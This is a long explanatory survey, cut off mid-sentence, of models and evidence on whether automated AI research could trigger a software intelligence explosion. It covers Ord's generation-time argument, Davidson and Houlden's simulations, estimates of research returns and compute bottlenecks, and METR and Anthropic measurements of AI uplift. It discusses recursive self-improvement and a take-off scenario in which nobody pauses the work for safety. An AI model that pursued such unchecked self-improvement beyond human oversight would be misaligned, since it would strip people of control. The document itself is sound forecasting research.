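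Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, but other researchers use it for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the difference is easy to miss. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05, the ratio is still 1.2 but the exponent is only 1.01, so progress accelerates much more gradually.

The equation also describes a growing supply of equally capable AI researchers, rather than researchers who become more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

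### How small differences change the outcome

Suppose efficiency first doubles in 6 months, and each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ−β is 0.1, this factor is 0.933, so the second doubling takes 5.6 months and the third takes 5.2. An endless series of these doublings would take a total of 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. In the model, efficiency rises above every finite level within that time, which mathematicians call divergence or a singularity. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

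| λ−β | Second doubling takes | 1,000-fold gain after | Million-fold gain after | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.4 months | 84 months | 251 months | never |
| 0 | 6.0 months | 60 months | 120 months | never |
| 0.1 | 5.6 months | 45 months | 67 months | 90 months |
| 0.3 | 4.9 months | 28 months | 31 months | 32 months |

In the model, progress keeps slowing indefinitely if λ−β is −0.1, but efficiency becomes infinite after seven and a half years if it is 0.1. These two cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After the first year, efficiency would have risen 3.8-fold at −0.1 and 4.2-fold at 0.1, a gap of about 10%. With λ−β at 0.3, it would have risen 4.8-fold.

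Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. By the date when the model diverges, some factor it leaves out must have begun to limit growth, such as a shortage of chips or a limit on how efficient software can be.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) added such a limit and put numbers into the model. They simulated a *software-only take-off*, in which algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays fixed. The take-off starts when a company fully automates its AI research by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assumed that nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or assess legal risks.

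Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and their version of the equation accounts for this. Because compute stays fixed, extra labour helps less, so they multiply λ by α, the weight they give to labour. With their central values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the one before. They were very unsure of these values, so they ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges below.

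| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| λα/β | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.8, and having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by about 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15. In a survey they cite, five AI researchers' estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20. They chose a cautious middle value of 8 for software, partly because weaker AI systems would have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

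They estimate the room for improvement by comparing AI with people. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would then cut training compute 10,000-fold, though they allow for a range of 100-fold to a million-fold. They estimate that going beyond the brain's efficiency, for example with better learning material and better algorithms, could bring a further gain of 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold. Growth in training compute and better software have together recently raised AI models' effective compute about tenfold a year, so they count each tenfold gain as one year of progress.

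Part of that estimate extends a scaling law well outside its range. Davidson and Houlden roughly count perhaps 10^14 connections in the brain, but only about 10^9 pieces of data taken in over 30 years. By Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 law, the brain would be severely under-trained, and a better-balanced learner could do as well with about 30,000 times less compute. But that law already fitted badly for models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the brain's figure would be 0.00001. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a different law, and they call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty".

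In the simulation, λα/β falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at software's limit. If it starts at its middle value of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Progress then begins to slow, although it may still be much faster than before automation. Without a limit, the model would diverge after about 11 months at the middle values.

Davidson and Houlden report these probabilities:

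| Progress at recent rates | Compressed into a year or less | Compressed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here includes the usual contribution from more compute. They assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one without new chips requires software to improve six times faster than it has recently. About 60% of the initial speed-ups in their range already exceed six. The 57% in the table could therefore be about the same if progress neither accelerated nor slowed after automation, and it mostly reflects their guess about the initial speed-up.

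The feedback matters more for the extreme outcomes. Compressing ten years of progress into four months requires software to improve 60 times faster than it has recently, which is almost twice the largest initial speed-up allowed in the simulations. Every simulation that achieved this did so because progress kept accelerating.

They also tried two more realistic versions of the model. In one, developers have to retrain each new AI system from scratch and use some of their software improvements to make training quicker. This hardly changed the probabilities. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research before fully automating it. This raised the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one to 32%, probably because this version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve and λα/β is higher.

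Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily be more than 3 times faster over a year and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a new paradigm. The last claim follows from their inputs, because even the version with a gradual start allows at most 19 years of progress. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. It does not represent particular abilities or research methods, and it assumes that further gains in effective compute will improve AI as much as they have in the past. It also holds compute fixed, which makes the forecast more cautious because companies would probably keep adding chips.

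### Why accelerating growth need not diverge

Ord accepts the algebra of the standard model but questions the form of its equation. In Jones's equation, the rate of progress depends on A raised to a fixed power, and any power above 1 makes A infinite in finite time. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log A, the percentage growth rate still rises without limit, so A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

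Adding up the doubling times shows why. In the worked example with λ−β = 0.1, each doubling takes 93.3% as long as the one before, and the infinite sum 6 + 5.6 + 5.2 + … is 90 months. With A × log A, the doubling times eventually shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and their sum grows without limit. Ord suggests that such growth could occur if every AI researcher benefited slightly from having more colleagues. But this would require a fairly precise balance, which could easily be upset if ideas became harder to find.

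Ord's more important objection is that the standard equation treats feedback as instantaneous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped to find the next. In practice a company has to develop an improvement, often train a new model with it, and start using that model. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear reactions.

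Fermi's pile shows how much generation time can matter. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. According to Yudkowsky, the doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediately released neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, too quickly for anyone to work a control rod by hand.

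If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite period only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that period, and the gains add up to more than any fixed limit. Individual gains can stay the same size or even shrink.

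In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would meet both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over designing the next generation. The second doubling then takes one year because the AI designers run twice as fast, the third takes six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years. This would require the time needed to build each new generation of chips to shrink towards zero as well.

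Without a delay, efficiency in the earlier example with λ−β = 0.3 diverges after 32 months. Suppose instead that AI systems can put their improvements to use only once a month, so the software in use at the start of each month sets the pace of improvement for that month. Efficiency then reaches about 940 times its starting level after 32 months and nearly 20,000 times after 36. It still grows faster than exponentially, but it never diverges.

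Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already redesign its own *scaffold*, the software and instructions around a model, in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, but each might still have a minimum.

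This suggests a take-off in phases. AI capability at first grows exponentially, at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, if each generation still improves on the last by about the same percentage. Finally, growth levels off as the technology approaches its limits. A model that predicts divergence could fit data from the second phase well, even though capability would never actually diverge.

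The choice of what to measure can also produce an apparent singularity. If an AI system's success rate on a task rises from 99% to 100%, the average time between its failures goes from a finite number to infinity, though nothing unusual has happened to the system. Ord warns that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, because an infinite horizon would mean only that a model could reliably do the tasks in METR's test at any length. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

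### Forecasting the next few years

Ord's argument does little to rule out a dangerous acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and progress otherwise followed the same curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but he considers even a constant tenfold speed-up a serious danger.

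A forecast of two or three years therefore depends little on whether growth would eventually diverge, and much more on the size of the first speed-up and the time each loop takes. In the example with monthly updates, efficiency rises about 44-fold in two years, compared with 103-fold with instantaneous feedback. A one-month delay thus removes more than half of the gain long before the predicted singularity.

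This affects Davidson and Houlden's results too, although their limit on software already prevents divergence. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, measured by how many extra AI researchers an improvement is worth. With an initial speed-up of 8, their middle value, it would double about every 11 days. Developers could probably change some prompts or scaffolds that often, but a loop that includes a long pretraining run would take much longer. In the version of the model with retraining, training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, with no lower limit. A firm minimum would make the most extreme results less likely, but it would have less effect on the forecast of three years' progress in one, which needs little or no further acceleration after the initial speed-up.

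A few months of accelerating growth would not show whether capability was heading for a singularity either. If some measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, a forecaster using the standard equation might conclude that it was. But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, capability would increase about 310-fold in a year and continue to accelerate without ever reaching a singularity. Ord considers a measured return above 1 to be limited evidence for an explosion, because returns can change later. Ord suggests that governments could require developers to report how long their loops take, especially those that include pretraining or reinforcement learning. Forecasters could then see whether the loops were getting shorter and how close they were to a minimum.

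## How well are the numbers in take-off models known?

Nobody knows the main inputs to take-off models well enough to tell whether fully automated AI research would speed up or slow down. For most inputs, published estimates fall on both sides of the value that separates the two outcomes. Several well-known forecasts also draw on the same few estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

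### Returns to software research

Fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips speeds up when returns to research (the ratio λ/β in the growth equation) are above 1, provided a shortage of experiments doesn't hold it back. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways to estimate this ratio. The simplest divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, so if efficiency grew by 30% a year and effort by 20%, the estimate would be 1.5.

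Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and progress by how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain in playing strength. The estimate was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 1.12. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, each doubling of efficiency would take about 80% longer than the last at the bottom of that interval, and 7% less time at the top.

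The central estimates for four other fields were all above 1, at 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. But for each field Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress, an average growth rate, and they measured effort by the number of published authors. None of the results was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, therefore gives most weight to chess. It also points out that the vision figure concerns the cost of training and the reinforcement learning figure concerns the amount of data needed. Neither directly measures how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips.

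A more basic problem is deciding what counts as research effort. A count of researchers leaves out the growing amount of compute they had for experiments, so it may credit them with progress that better hardware made possible. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used these estimates to judge whether AI progress would accelerate after full automation. They regarded computer vision as the closest match to modern AI. They argued that counting improvements made after training might double the figure, and that counting new abilities, which efficiency measures miss, might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They reduced it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data came from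 a period when researchers had more compute every year, which would not be true in a software-only take-off.

These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the remaining range is very wide. Suppose software first doubles in one month. In Eth and Davidson's model, with returns of 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and software would be 13 times better after a year. With returns of 2, the model would diverge in about three and a half months. Even returns below 1 could mean rapid change. At 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware combined.

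Davidson and Houlden's simulations, with a central value of 1.2, are not an independent check. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that both studies rely heavily on Erdil and colleagues' estimates.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Automation would greatly increase the supply of research labour without adding any chips for experiments. Whether that helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs would use four times as much compute per researcher at an elasticity of 2, but only 1.4 times as much at 0.5.

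When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the scarce input limits research output, however much of the other is added. In the standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, a hundred times more labour with the same compute raises output about 30-fold at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, output slightly less than doubles, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

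Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily labour can replace compute at frontier AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily.

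They then replaced raw compute in the model with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those models keep growing. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values aren't possible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

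The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of compute itself, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if compute and people can replace each other. The other uses the price of a single near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

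The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant from year to year, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, even though the estimate moved from above 1 to below 1.

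Evidence from the wider economy favours a bottleneck. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research labour in the United States from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure output. AI research may differ, because better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did to predict GPT-4's loss.

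However, extrapolation may not remove the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu show that if a company can always learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many, but the elasticity stays the same. To escape the limit this way, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed compute would require ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

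### Does better software depend on bigger training runs?

Compute may also limit progress if the best algorithms only help in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an estimated 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach a given performance. They tested known innovations at different scales and found that the efficiency gains grew with training compute.

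Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as a yearly gain of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over eleven years, these rates would compound to about 90-fold and 24,000-fold. The biggest contributors included the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the compute-optimal balance of model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022.

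In an extreme version of this dependence, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling T as well then raises capability to 400. An army of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be producing algorithms that nobody could use.

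They also offer a less restrictive explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. We can't tell from past data how well that search would go, because compute at the leading companies has never stopped growing.

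The nearest thing to a test of progress without larger models is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses it to measure progress at a fixed scale. According to METR (2026), this analysis and a separate one by Whitfill both found that the number of operations needed had fallen about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019. Progress without larger models is therefore possible, though slower than the 2.5-fold rate at the frontier. Even the slower rate may overstate progress in a world with fixed compute, because many of the winning ideas came from research outside the contest, where compute was growing.

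### The response of research to capability

The least certain part of Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loop is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve. In a draft calibration, they calculate how large this response would need to be for the product of the loop's three responses to exceed 1.

They set returns to research at 1 because, by recent estimates, algorithmic efficiency, company staff and the stock of chips all roughly triple each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute. On this estimate, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The response of research effort to capability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more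 than Opus 4.7.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

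This conclusion depends on returns to research being close to 1. The table repeats the calculation across Eth and Davidson's full range, using three estimates of the productivity gain. The two lower estimates are the ends of the range technical workers reported in a METR survey. A result above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Returns of 0.5 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 2 |
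|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |

The results differ by a factor of 16, and only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. Returns of 2 are plausible, because Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all of training improves tenfold a year. With staff and chips still tripling, that would put returns at about 2.1. But research output rises less than staff productivity, because research also needs compute.

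The table also shows an average over more than a year, and the current response may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers now find them much more useful.

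Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the response, using older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computing per task. These studies imply that one ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies of the same model. The effect on research as a whole also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which no company publishes. For the loop to sustain itself, that share would have to be about half at the upper estimate, while at the lower estimate even the entire budget would fall slightly short.

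Acceleration might also be brief if AI can improve only some parts of training, because the other parts would then limit progress, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's argument. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They expect acceleration in tasks that software can check, such as programming and mathematics, before any in broader abilities. Their calibration leaves out the money that more capable models bring in, which can add to acceleration by paying for more chips.

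### What public records show

Public contests might show whether AI is already speeding up algorithm research. METR classified the 77 records set in the NanoGPT speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. All four were fairly shallow improvements, such as a faster way to read memory, but so were many recent human records. Shallow and moderate ideas also produced about 21-fold of the total 31-fold gain, so an AI system that could find only such ideas might still contribute a lot, at least until they ran out.

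Gains seem to run out quickly for AI agents working alone. In July, METR (2026) compared what people and agents achieve on the speedrun for the same money. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave AI agents the code behind a record from March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than people on small budgets, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Above a budget of at most about $3,000, METR would have achieved more by spending the money on people.

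METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly takes all the fruit within its reach, and sending it back to the same tree brings little more. This is evidence against the idea that a company can speed up research indefinitely by running more copies of the same model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of better models, which may find improvements the current one can't, or about people and agents working together. The estimate of human costs is also rough. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so running them more economically would lower that cost.

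METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at a wider range of fields. It found a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 in just over seven months of 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics had also sped up somewhat, but seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun and Stockfish, showed no clear acceleration.

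Those seven measures are a weak guide to what is happening inside AI companies. Some rarely change, such as a text-compression contest with no new record since October 2023, and AI has played little or no visible part in most of the seven. People have also spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities. AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with frontier AI development. The public record therefore shows that AI can greatly speed up some kinds of discovery, but it doesn't show whether AI research is one of them.

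### Friction at every step

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in the Interconnects blog essay *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to AI research without causing a fast take-off. He expects large gains, but thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential because each step of the self-improvement loop loses some of the benefit.

Part of the loss comes from the kind of work AI can automate. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as test loss, but a model with a lower test loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers balance many goals. Lambert writes that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

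Each additional agent also helps less than the last. Lambert says that a researcher can gain a lot from running three or four agents, but that few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have similar ideas. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If agents can share 95% of a project and the rest has to happen in sequence, ten agents finish it about 7 times faster than one, while a thousand finish it only about 20 times faster. People will also still decide which projects get expensive compute, and Lambert doubts that they will hand billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone.

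METR's results on the speedrun support the point about diminishing returns. But Lambert does not estimate how much each kind of friction weakens the loop, and friction alone doesn't rule out acceleration. A loop that loses half its strength to friction still accelerates if it would otherwise have had more than twice the strength needed to do so. Some of the frictions may shrink as models improve, since a better model might come up with the 300 tasks itself.

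In an informal note on METR's website, Cunningham and Whitfill list many possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments, training compute and the narrowness of AI's skills. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading of each bottleneck taken separately, but several moderate ones could together stop an acceleration. The strength of the feedback loop is a product of several factors, so three losses of 20% would cut it almost in half.

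### Which observations would help most

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weak data and poorly specified models, and that targeted experiments would help most. One reader replied that researchers should instead study what prevents AI from doing the necessary tasks, such as its need for large amounts of training data. Such research could explain why the loop is weak or strong, but only measurement can show how close it is to the threshold.

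The most useful experiment would directly measure how research productivity changes with model capability. A company could randomly assign some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much their work improves training. The difference would probably be large enough to detect. If the two models were ten ECI points apart and productivity rose 9% per point, the teams with the newer model would be about 2.4 times as productive. At the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, they would be about 4.7 times as productive. The main drawback is that some teams would have to work with a worse model for months.

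A similar trial could settle the dispute about compute by randomly varying how many researchers and how much experimental compute each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the trial cheaper by using AI labour in place of people. A company could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If they expected doubling either one alone to help little but doubling both to help a lot, that would suggest a bottleneck.

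Some of the other missing numbers already exist in company records. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would help show whether algorithms are improving threefold or tenfold a year. The researchers also ask how companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales would show how much of the progress could continue without larger training runs.

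## How much faster do AI tools make the people who build AI?

AI tools almost certainly make staff at the leading AI companies faster, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The speedup is usually called *uplift*, meaning how many times as much a researcher or engineer produces with AI tools as without them. Estimates for 2026 range from about 1.5 to 12. The high estimates come from people judging their own work, which they often do badly, and the controlled experiments that could correct these estimates have become hard to run.

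### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested tools from early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains, the developers picked 246 tasks of an hour or two each from their to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI, so they couldn't save it for the tasks that suited it best.

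In METR's study, tasks took developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

The slowdown estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to people working on code they already knew very well. One of the researchers also points out, in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at working without it. A trial that compares work with and without AI would then find a larger speed-up even if the AI were no better.

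The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI, but they were actually working about 0.84 times as fast. They had overestimated their speed by about half. That error is more relevant today than the slowdown, because much of the later evidence consists of similar self-assessments.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to cut task time, by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. In February 2026, METR said it considered the data unreliable.

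The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

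METR thinks its figures probably understate how much time AI saves, because developers may not submit the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 90% on the other half, and that all of them would take equally long by hand. A developer who submits only the first half will appear to save 10%, although the true average is 50%. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not say how much more.

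Working time had also become harder to define. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could not easily say how many hours a task had taken them. These problems get worse as the tools improve, so this trial design becomes less informative as uplift grows.

### Speed and value

METR next surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders about their work between February and April 2026. It distinguished *speed*, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from *value*, meaning how much more useful work a person produced with AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days. That is a large gain in speed, but the gain in value may be small, because without AI the researcher might have skipped the chart without hurting the project.

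The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked three differently worded questions about value, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

These figures may still be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Only two had publicly visible work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not representative.

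In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff, who reported a 50% productivity gain. According to the Japanese technology writer Kawasaki, 27% of the work Claude helped with would not otherwise have been done. Counting the hours those tasks would have taken by hand overstates how much AI has helped with the most important work.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides the most detailed public figures from inside a frontier company. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the codebase as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company also says it does not reward people for writing more lines, so they have no direct incentive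 to inflate the count.

Self-reports have risen quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-assessment. If staff overstated their uplift by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor.

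By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The figures come from METR's 11-week investigation of the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because staff had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

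Other judgements from early 2026 were much more modest. In an Anthropic survey about Claude Mythos Preview, only 1 of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. The closest comparable figure for OpenAI is an outsider's estimate. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI sped up research engineering at both companies by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

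Anthropic also gives each new model the same engineering task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against expecting a similar gain in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which suits AI well.

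In another experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

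Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in records of real work sessions when a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human or the AI had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

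Anthropic acknowledges that this does not mean the models have better judgement than the researchers, because it deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would do better overall only if the researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that the models improved, since they all faced the same moments.

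### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa argues that the code figure alone implies an uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers. This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree. The argument starts from a standard economic formula for output that requires two kinds of work,

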